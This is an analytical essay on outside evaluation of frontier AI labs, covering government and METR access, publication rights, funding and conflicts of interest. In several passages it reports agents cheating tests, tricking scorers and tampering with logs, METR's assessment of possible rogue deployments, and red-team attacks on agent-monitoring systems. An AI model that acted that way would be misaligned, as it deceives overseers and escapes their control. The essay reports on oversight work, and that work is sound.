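In September 2026 the White House wanted the AI industry to find ways to police itself. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) quotes a White House official who said that companies have the most expertise in AI and understand what the government's voluntary framework requires. The official said the leading companies should agree on what they want, and can throttle their own models if they think the situation is so dire.

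Trump expressed the same view at the end of the month. After six technology leaders signed a voluntary accord with him, he told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. The accord commits companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single method.

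There is a reasonable case for this, since companies have the models, the computing power and most of the specialists, and can act on a result immediately. They have sometimes arranged outside scrutiny without being legally required to. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's systems, and OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its risk assessment for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that outside assessment can be particularly helpful in specialised or classified areas where developers lack data or expertise, but warns that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely.

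Brundage and colleagues note that companies in other industries pay Underwriters Laboratories, an independent testing organisation, to certify their products. This works if customers avoid uncertified products. METR's main concern is the danger to strangers from a model that is still inside the company, and customers do not have the same reason to guard against that. Brundage and colleagues also say that excessive self-certification contributed to the Boeing 737 MAX disasters.

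The official's own complaint that the companies "haven't agreed on anything" weakens the case. Competition makes agreement harder, because a company that accepts demanding tests may fall behind one that does not. Henry Papadatos runs SaferAI, which rates developers' safety policies. He told Curi that companies' efforts were good but relied on their goodwill, which he did not think was enough.

Some White House officials and AI executives also complain that existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. Critics have singled out people at METR for personal ties to those companies and to effective altruism, a charitable movement with a strong interest in AI risk. METR replies that it takes no money from frontier developers. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked for developers are well suited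 to evaluating models.

Even if the complaint is fair, it is a poor argument for self-policing, because evaluators whom the companies choose and pay would probably be closer to those companies than METR is. It is a better argument for government testing, or for a profession with strict conflict-of-interest rules.

It is also a reason to look for more evaluators. Curi mentions Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, thinks many current evaluations concentrate on performance and neglect things like how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Rivals would have the expertise to find faults and a strong incentive to look for them, but they would also have a reason to exaggerate what they found. Few companies would want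 to show a competitor an unreleased model.

### Where the views part

The four views differ both on what testers may see and on what they may publish. A government can study classified details and publish almost nothing, while METR thinks the public has a right to know about risks it did not agree to. Brundage and colleagues would send the full audit to a company's board, and sometimes to a regulator, and publish a summary. If companies organise the checking, they can decide what testers see and what they publish.

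The views also differ on whether ties to government make a tester more or less trustworthy. Supporters of state testing see accountability to ministers as a safeguard. But ministers also want investment and growth, and they could pressure a state institute or a non-profit that it funds. To reduce this risk, Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments should have the power to appoint and remove members of the board of the oversight body they propose.

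Finally, they disagree about whether findings matter if nobody has to act on them. The White House expects companies to respond to a real danger for their own reasons, while Papadatos does not think goodwill is enough. Past cases can partly answer this question, because testers have examined models before release for more than three years and it is sometimes possible to see what the developers did next.

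## What companies let testers see and publish

A developer that agrees to outside testing usually decides which version of the model testers get, how long they have it and what they may publish. Developers often give national bodies models with fewer safeguards, and governments can use classified material in their tests. Non-profits began with less access, but METR has since seen a good deal of internal evidence at several companies. Recent arguments are mostly about how much of that evidence the public may see.

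### What the US government gets

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before release, assess them again afterwards and do related research. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements dating from 2024, when CAISI was still US AISI, and had renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The older agreements already covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

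Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that every major American frontier developer now took part in the testing. But the five participating companies do not include Meta, which has its own frontier models and joined the testing agreement at Bletchley.

By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. The total is hard to interpret because CAISI did not say how many took place before release or how thorough they were, and a week of automated questions would count the same as two months of expert testing.

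Developers frequently provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies can join an evaluation, and a group of government specialists called the TRAINS Taskforce regularly gives feedback. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Classified testing is probably CAISI's biggest advantage over a non-profit, since it lets CAISI ask questions that no one could send to a company's ordinary servers.

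CAISI has no permanent legal standing. Tom's Hardware reported in May that lawmakers had drafted bills to give it that standing but had not passed any.

### The voluntary US testing framework

The day before CAISI's announcement, news reports suggested the White House was considering a mandatory review of models before release, prompted by Claude Mythos. The executive order Trump signed on 2 June was weaker. It set up the classified cyber assessments overseen by the NSA director, and companies can decline to take part. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* described it as a request for previews of powerful new models.

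An official said in early August that the White House had finished the framework for these tests by the order's deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported at the time that the White House had not published the document, the measures it would use or the date when companies would start. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

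It is reasonable to keep some details secret, because a developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to pass them, and an attacker might learn which weaknesses worry the government most. Neither reason applies to a start date. Without the measures, outsiders cannot judge how demanding a standard a model met by passing.

The White House and several leading companies later released another voluntary document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

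### What the British institute gets, and when

AISI relies on similar agreements. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that Microsoft announced one with AISI alongside its agreement with CAISI. OpenAI's work with the two institutes has included joint attacks on its safeguards against biological misuse and security tests of whole products, according to brainai-pro.pages.dev's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a second-hand summary of an OpenAI post. Testing a whole product can reveal faults that testing the model alone would miss, such as a weakness in how the product uses a browser.

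Early access does not always give testers enough time. AISI had GPT-6 Astra before its release but could not finish its work on monitoring. AISI usually has to wait for the public release of open models from Chinese developers. It can still use tests then to warn people who defend computer networks, but the results come too late to change the decision to publish the weights.

### How METR's access grew

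ARC Evals tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023 under informal arrangements. The companies also provided computing credits, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*.

METR published some of its reports months after the models were released. METR's *Featured Research* dates the report on GPT-4o to 7 August 2024, almost three months after OpenAI released the model, and the report on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 30 October, four months after Anthropic released it. These are publication dates, so METR may have had the models earlier. Its reports on o1-preview and GPT-5 came out on release day.

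OpenAI described its usual terms in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). By default, testers get models that the company intends to release, and they get more access when a test requires it. For GPT-5, OpenAI supplied early checkpoints and some of its own test results. Testers in biology and cybersecurity could use the model both with and without its safeguards, and several organisations could read its chain of thought. Where necessary, OpenAI agreed not to keep data from the tests.

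OpenAI sometimes asks outsiders to review its experiments instead of running their own. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, it trained the model to be as dangerous as it could to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. OpenAI thought few outside groups had the equipment and skill to repeat this, so it showed reviewers, including METR, the methods and results over several weeks and asked for recommendations. That was a sensible use of scarce staff, but reviewers are less likely than outsiders running their own tests to notice a danger the company never thought to test for.

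Anthropic gave METR a different kind of evidence for the review that METR published in October 2025, sharing both the redacted and the unredacted drafts of its risk report. METR then asked for more non-public evidence and received it in writing and in conversation, and both documents went through several revisions as a result. METR could therefore question the company's reasoning as well as the model's behaviour.

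The access that governments and private evaluators have had now compares roughly as follows.

| | National bodies | Non-profits and other private evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the model | Unreleased models, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Early and final versions, sometimes without safeguards; since 2026 also some companies' best internal models |
| Time | Up to 30 days before selected partners, under the US order | Three days for Apollo Research with GPT-6 Astra; ten business days for METR with Claude Opus 5.5; months for some company-wide work |
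| Written reasoning | AISI studied GPT-6 Astra's | METR read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought |
| Internal evidence | AISI has privileged access to companies' development approaches | METR has seen unredacted risk reports, details of internal monitoring and data on unreleased models |
| Classified material | CAISI can test in classified settings | Usually none |

Governments are better placed to test models on dangerous subjects, where safeguards and secrecy matter most. METR's access to records and staff is more useful for judging what a company does with its own models. These are broad tendencies, because agreements differ and companies publish few of them in full.

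### Who approves a report

OpenAI attached excerpts from its testing contracts to the November 2025 post. One excerpt lets a tester publish research based on its work, but only after OpenAI approves each publication in writing. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and any work the tester produced by using them.

The contract covers any version still unreleased when the tester wants to publish, so some results stop being confidential after a public release. But under this wording, results from a version without safeguards might stay confidential, because OpenAI never releases that version. Under a second excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

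OpenAI reviews testers' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The accuracy check is useful because outsiders with two weeks' access can easily misunderstand a system. But the right to approve publications would also let a company block a report it disliked. The contract's terms are confidential too, so a tester could not readily tell anyone what it had agreed to.

The known redactions to METR's GPT-5 report were modest. Lucas Sato of METR listed them in a public comment: details and exact wording of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR gave OpenAI on 1 August, six days before the release. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions.

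METR also restricts its own staff. Only the researchers on an evaluation can see an unreleased model's output, and they refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". In February 2026 METR published part of its policy, in which it warns staff that even confirming that METR lacks access to something can reveal information. Staff must base any comments about a developer on public information. These rules make it easier for companies to trust METR with secrets, but they also keep a worried researcher from hinting informally at a concern.

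Still, METR has publicly criticized a company whose cooperation it depends on. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought Anthropic's survey of people about their use of its models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

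### The Frontier Risk Report

METR got better publication terms for a project that covered four companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on 19 May, assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March and worked like this:

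1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought.
2. The companies also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going.
3. METR ran its own tests and considered the results alongside public sources, the companies' information and its three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring. It asked whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to go rogue.
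4. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It made some small corrections and additions in response to their comments, but it did not ask for their approval.

The last step was the main improvement, because some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval. The companies could keep evidence out of this report, but they could not veto METR's judgement that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, though not highly robust ones.

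METR listed several weaknesses of the process. A company could withdraw at any time before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not announce the withdrawal. All four named companies stayed to the end, but readers cannot know whether a fifth began and then withdrew. The option to withdraw may also have affected what METR wrote, since a harsh private report could have led a company to leave.

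Companies could remove or anonymise their non-public information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it accepted losing some interesting supporting details. It required fairly strong reasons to object to a redaction because it wanted to keep good relations with the companies.

For the same reason, METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. A careful author might drop such claims anyway. METR probably did more harm by trying not to invite comparisons between the companies. Readers can learn that the industry has a problem but not which company has the worst one, and a company has less reason to improve when its failings appear only as part of an average.

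METR stood by its conclusions, and its report is easier to trust because it describes these compromises. METR said future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public. It tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026.

### Payment and free tokens

METR takes no money from AI companies, and it considers independent funding part of keeping its research accurate. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, it discloses in its assessments any conflict it could not remove.

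METR still benefits from the companies it assesses, because they give it free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A company could withdraw its tokens after a critical report, and METR would then have to pay for them. Donations might cover that expense, but they could not buy access to an unreleased model.

OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, either by paying them directly or by covering the cost of using its models, and some decline it. OpenAI says no payment depends on the result, and Apollo Research applies the same condition to its fees. This rules out paying for a favorable result, but a firm that depends on fees may still hope for another contract, and METR also hopes to be invited back. The two differ less than it first appears, because if OpenAI stopped working with both, Apollo Research would lose income and access, and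 METR would lose access and tokens.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

In September 2026 the companies made a more ambitious promise to host embedded evaluators, who would work inside a company with access close to an employee's and would not have to wait for each new model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this in his essay of 12 September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it.

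Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's position in some of the talks appeared to have changed by 8 October.

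Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it did not want approval over the full text of reports, but that it would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose that it had made major redactions. Much of the account is consistent with these replies, since the right to approve a new evaluator's report gives Anthropic considerable control.

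The companies worried that an evaluator might take their secrets to a rival, a reasonable fear when the evaluator sees unreleased models at several competing companies. Evaluators are also targets for thieves. In August 2026 METR reported that attackers had stolen one of its API keys earlier that year and later probed its infrastructure. The key only gave access to public models, and METR believed the attackers had not reached any sensitive information.

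One proposal was to bar people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Another was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work. The second seems worse for safety because staff may be less candid about a problem when a colleague is listening.

A dispute about the Hugging Face investigation added to the concern. OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report and removed non-public data, according to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian summary of Reuters' reporting. The researchers said the main conclusions had not changed. More than 200 scientists and researchers signed an open letter calling for full independence, broad access to models and protection from retaliation by the companies.

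METR proposed its own principles on 14 October. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Private interviews would rule out the kind of supervision the companies had discussed.

### METR inside Anthropic

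The next day Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remained off limits.

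Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require only narrowly defined kinds of redactions, and METR can publicly challenge them without revealing the redacted material. This is a clear improvement on the silent redactions in the Frontier Risk Report.

Anthropic gives other evaluators less access under its three-tier system. Those on the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is on this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators on the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. METR is so far the only evaluator on the highest tier. Faculty, which did paid work for the UK before Bletchley and now belongs to Accenture, is also due to work with Anthropic, at an early stage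 and with more limited access.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's day-to-day work fairly well, but Anthropic selected METR and could presumably end the arrangement, while banks cannot choose or dismiss their inspectors.

In a separate project, METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing staff and studying internal data for its November report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR acknowledged that readers had to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

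Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that details about the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, worsening the risks.

His argument is stronger than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets, because publishing ways to speed up AI progress could do harm. But it would also justify hiding almost any evidence about the speed of AI research, one of the subjects outsiders most need to check. METR was free to reach its own conclusion, and many of its findings matched McCandlish's view, but nobody else could test its reasoning against the full evidence. As a compromise, a second evaluator could see the unredacted material and say publicly whether it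 agreed with METR.

### OpenAI's four assessors

METR was already doing some work inside OpenAI. On 22 October it published the results of an exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and found new vulnerabilities.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The assessors can receive some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs.

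| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities within that run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
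| Transluce, a research non-profit | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo Research's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions or makes them harder to assess. It cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research can say so.

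That last rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also makes a whistleblower's account hard to use, especially if the only documents that could support it are outside the agreed scope. Testers can report the refusal, which gives some protection, since a series of refusals would look bad.

Apollo Research has also gained the access to training that it had argued for. It can study checkpoints, relevant training data and records of how OpenAI intervened during training, and then assess whether training gave the models a reason to subvert their developers. Four months is much better than the three days it had with GPT-6 Astra.

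Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the arrangements fell well short of Altman's promise. The assessors have no access to Slack, where much of the company's internal discussion happens, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. None of the four projects examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed scope was narrower.

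Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, reportedly over how they shared information in an outside collaboration, also saw the plan as a retreat. They had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had watched outside assessors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" The published terms support the researchers' main complaint, though former employees in a dispute with a company are not neutral witnesses. The dismissals might also make current staff more careful about what they tell an assessor, whatever the contracts allow.

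Goodfire's position is the most awkward. Mowshowitz, citing a report in The Information, notes that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire rejected the idea, which suggests it values its independence. But Mowshowitz thought its project looked much like contract work, and the project's main audience is OpenAI, the company being assessed. The work may make OpenAI's models safer without telling the public much about them.

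OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their first phase, a pilot, with about eight weeks of work in early 2027. Transluce would then have access to more models and learn how test results inform OpenAI's release decisions.

### Tests that hide the questions and the model

Some of the conflict over secrets may have a technical solution. In an ordinary test through an API, the tester never sees the model's weights, but the questions pass through the developer's computers. The developer might then train its next model on them, even by accident, which would inflate later scores. A promise to delete the data helps, but the tester has to trust the developer to keep it, and that may not be enough for classified questions.

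AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a protected area of a computer to try to avoid this problem. In a typical design, the developer and the tester first agree on the program that will run the test. The computer's hardware loads that program into the protected area and issues a signed record of exactly what it loaded, which both sides check. The developer then sends in the encrypted weights and the tester sends in the encrypted questions, and the keys work only inside the protected area. The program runs the test there and releases only the results that both sides agreed to share.

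In March 2026, CAISI also began working on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). It is working with OpenMined, one of the Frontier AI Taskforce's partners in 2023.

Even if the hardware and program work as both sides believe, the tester still needs a way to confirm that the developer has loaded the model it actually uses, not a safer version.

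A harder problem is that a score alone can mislead. METR read transcripts to find out how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, and would have missed this in a sealed test that released only a pass rate. The two sides could agree to give the tester the transcripts, but these contain the model's outputs and perhaps its raw reasoning, which developers often want to keep confidential. Sealed tests are therefore best suited to questions with clear answers, such as a classified set about weapons. To investigate how a company trains and monitors its models, evaluators still need documents and staff who are free to talk to them.

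## How independent the evaluators are of the governments they work with

METR has staff inside Anthropic. It also advises the European AI Office, which can fine Anthropic, and takes money from AISI, which tests Anthropic's models. Its independence from governments therefore matters to companies as well as the public. A company that suspects an evaluator of working for a regulator will share less with it, and voters may wonder whether a minister could soften a report on a company the government wants to attract.

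A government could influence an evaluator by paying it, exchanging staff with it, choosing what it tests or restricting what it publishes. It can have some of these kinds of influence without the others. For example, an evaluator funded entirely by private donations can still sign a secrecy agreement that stops it from publishing anything.

### Government money

METR names its government funders but does not publish what they pay. It lists AISI as a supporter alongside the Audacious Project (a funding scheme housed at TED, the conference organiser), foundations such as Pew and Packard, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It separately describes its contract with the European AI Office as "a small part" of its income.

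That contract probably came out of a tender that the European Commission opened in spring 2025. In the notice, titled *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Commission sought contractors to help the AI Office check whether developers comply with the Act. It divided the work into six lots. Five covered particular kinds of risk, including loss of control, and the sixth covered software for testing agents. METR describes its contract in much the same terms as the Commission uses for the loss-of-control lot, but the notice does not name any winners, so the link is an inference.

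MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) put the tender at €9 million, and the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives the exact figure as €9,080,000. If the six lots were equal, each would be worth about €1.5 million, or roughly $1.7 million at the exchange rate of the time. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. A $1.7 million contract would equal about 2.4% of that, and the whole tender about a seventh. The comparison is rough because both the contract and the commitments may run for several years.

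METR could probably do without the European money. Paying all of its roughly 35 staff the highest salary it has advertised, $503,000, would cost about $17.6 million a year, so $71 million would cover four years of salaries. Its dependence on AISI is harder to judge because the $71 million could include money from AISI.

METR's *Why donate?* argues that support from a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations trustworthy. Donors who give through its main donation platform cannot restrict their gifts to a particular project. METR refuses money from AI companies but has no such ban for governments. It has a reason to accept whatever funding it can get, since it competes with AI companies for staff. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that fundraising limits METR's recruiting to some degree.

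Epoch AI, the research group that built MirrorCode with METR, is less strict about who pays it. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists consultations for the UK's technology department in 2024/25 and technical consultations for the European AI Office in 2026, but gives no amounts. Epoch AI also does paid work for developers, including model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI. It tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants to avoid subsidising its clients, and spends any profit on its mission, mainly public research. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, which gives it a financial interest in the industry it studies.

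Most of the money that Epoch AI itemises comes from Coefficient Giving, a private grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. It has given Epoch AI about $48 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Losing a government client would probably hurt Epoch AI much less than losing Coefficient Giving. METR's long list of donors looks safer, but the list doesn't give amounts, so outsiders can't tell whether one donor dominates.

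AISI has also made larger purchases from other organisations. In July 2025 its parent department gave Rethink Priorities UK a contract for research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities. The contract was worth £5 million, double the department's first estimate, according to DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). The department received 18 bids and weighted quality at 70%, price at 20% and social value at 10%. This process was more open than the direct awards of 2023 and early 2024. But a small organisation with a £5 million government contract may find it harder to contradict its client than METR would.

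| Recipient | Government payer | Work | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | AISI | Not specified | Not published |
| METR | European AI Office | Methods for assessing loss of control | "A small part" of METR's income |
| Epoch AI | UK technology department, 2024/25 | Consultations | Not published |
| Epoch AI | European AI Office, 2026 | Technical consultations | Not published |
| Rethink Priorities UK | UK technology department, for AISI, 2025 | Research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities | £5 million |
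| SaferAI | UK technology department, for AISI, 2025 | Review of AISI's risk assessment methods | £63,542.92 |

Officials hired SaferAI, without competition, to review AISI's own methods, according to DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial's *Justification* (2025). The contract is the smallest with a known price. It is healthy for a government tester to ask for outside criticism, but AISI was both the client and the organisation under review. People worry about the same conflict of interest when an AI company pays its auditor.

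METR may soon be in a similar position, because it plans to review AISI's July 2026 incident and AISI is one of its funders.

### METR's conflict-of-interest rules

METR's policy of disclosing any conflict it cannot remove leaves some room for judgement, but its rules on money are stricter. It refuses even donations directed by employees of frontier companies, and it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its research page.

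METR's public summary of the policy is about assessments of companies. A review of AISI does not quite fit that description, but readers would have the same reason to want a disclosure. METR could publish the size of AISI's contribution with the review, since a grant of £5 million would raise much more serious doubts than one of £50,000.

### Christiano's career

Paul Christiano has worked for a developer, a non-profit and two governments. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He also founded ARC, where Barnes started ARC Evals. By September 2023 he was on the advisory board of the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce. He became head of AI safety at US AISI in April 2024 and is now a senior technical adviser at its successor, CAISI. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI announced that he was joining the board of its foundation.

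Some press accounts overstated his roles. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) stated that he had led the American agency, but he was a member of its staff. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its non-profit foundation, but he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. His position is still powerful, because the foundation controls the company and he sits on the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI.

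The first overlap came in 2023, when the Frontier AI Taskforce chose ARC Evals as a partner. ARC Evals was then still part of ARC, which Christiano, one of the taskforce's advisers, had co-founded. The taskforce announced its advisory board and the partnership in the same report, and did not mention whether Christiano had any part in choosing ARC Evals. The choice is easy to defend on merit, since few people knew how to run these tests, but it would have been even easier to defend if the taskforce had stated that Christiano was not involved.

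The taskforce did have rules for such cases. It followed the technology department's usual conflict-of-interest policy and, at the end of a term, the standard business appointment rules, which let the government delay a former official's next job or attach conditions to it. The department's most senior civil servant was responsible for the taskforce's spending, and Hogarth reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary. These rules covered the government's own appointees, but the taskforce did not announce any equivalent for the staff of ARC Evals, who worked from outside.

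The second overlap is ongoing, because Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board while he remains an adviser at CAISI, which tests OpenAI's models. He will therefore recuse himself at CAISI from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, including those of other companies. The wider recusal is sensible, since a bad result for a competitor could help OpenAI, but it means that CAISI loses an experienced evaluator for its main technical work. It also doesn't remove any knowledge he already has of competitors' unreleased models.

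Financial News reported criticism that AI companies hire senior officials to influence regulation. That is a fair worry about a series of such appointments, but OpenAI gives a different reason for appointing Christiano, calling him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. He could well make OpenAI more careful. Outsiders would still have more confidence in CAISI if its advisers did not help govern the companies it tests.

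### The marriage and METR's reply

Christiano's new board seat also led to criticism of METR. Curi reported that Christiano is married to one of the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, so he now helps oversee the company his spouse investigated. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

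The dates support METR. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 27 August that the investigators had recently published their report, and OpenAI announced the appointment 13 days later. The findings were also embarrassing for OpenAI, and someone doing the company a favour would probably have written a gentler report. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI's agents developed a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours, spent days trying to trick the scorer and tried to tamper with logs.

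However, METR did not say in its reply when talks about the appointment began, and companies usually talk to a future director for some time before announcing the appointment. Christiano had also worked at OpenAI for four years, so he already had a personal tie to the company, though a weaker one.

Christiano was already on the foundation's board when OpenAI agreed in November to let METR study misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run, so METR can't use the timing to defend this newer work. METR could follow its own policy by keeping the investigator off that project or disclosing the marriage in its report.

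### Other staff moves

Evaluators and governments recruit from the same small group of people. The taskforce drew staff from its partners, and AISI later recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025).

People also leave METR for government. Michael Chen, who worked on policy at METR, became AI science adviser to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, according to *Michael Chen*, a profile by MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. He advises state officials on serious AI incidents and on the dangers of models that developers use internally, including sabotage by agents and automated AI research. These are METR's main subjects. California can also draw on METR directly, because METR belongs to the state's Cybersecurity Task Force.

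Moves like Chen's give a government knowledge it would struggle to get otherwise, but they could also make its view of AI risk depend heavily on how one organisation thinks. METR's researchers could also avoid criticising a government because they hoped to work for it, but AI companies pay far more, so researchers are probably more tempted to avoid criticising companies. Curi mentions an Anthropic employee who recently moved in the other direction, to METR.

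### Who chooses what to test

METR is a separate legal entity, so it can set its own research programme, and no minister appoints its leaders. It planned to spend the money it raised in 2026 on studying autonomous capabilities, tracking whether AI is speeding up its own development, evaluating monitoring systems, assessing risks and investigating incidents.

METR's recent research fits that plan. For the Frontier Risk Report, it used four of its own benchmarks, two from elsewhere and eight open-ended challenges, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The challenges ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. METR told its donors that their support had made this work possible.

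The European contract gives METR less freedom, at least if it follows the tender. The Commission specified the subject of each lot and what it wanted from the contractors:

- workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds
- new evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission
- a way of fitting existing public evaluations into the same framework
- a standard procedure and reporting template for risk assessments
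- more complex tests on request, such as red teaming and uplift studies
- regular briefings on new models, incidents and safeguards

A contractor doing this work would influence the regulator too. It would help decide when a model counts as dangerous by helping to write the thresholds, and the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. Developers might reasonably object if METR helped set a threshold and then tested their models against it. The AI Office makes the final decisions, which limits the problem, but it may rely heavily on its contractor's advice if it is short of experts.

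Government money could also influence METR more gradually, by making some subjects easier to fund than others. There is little reason to think this has happened with loss of control, since METR's founder was already worried, before the AI Office existed, about models seizing power.

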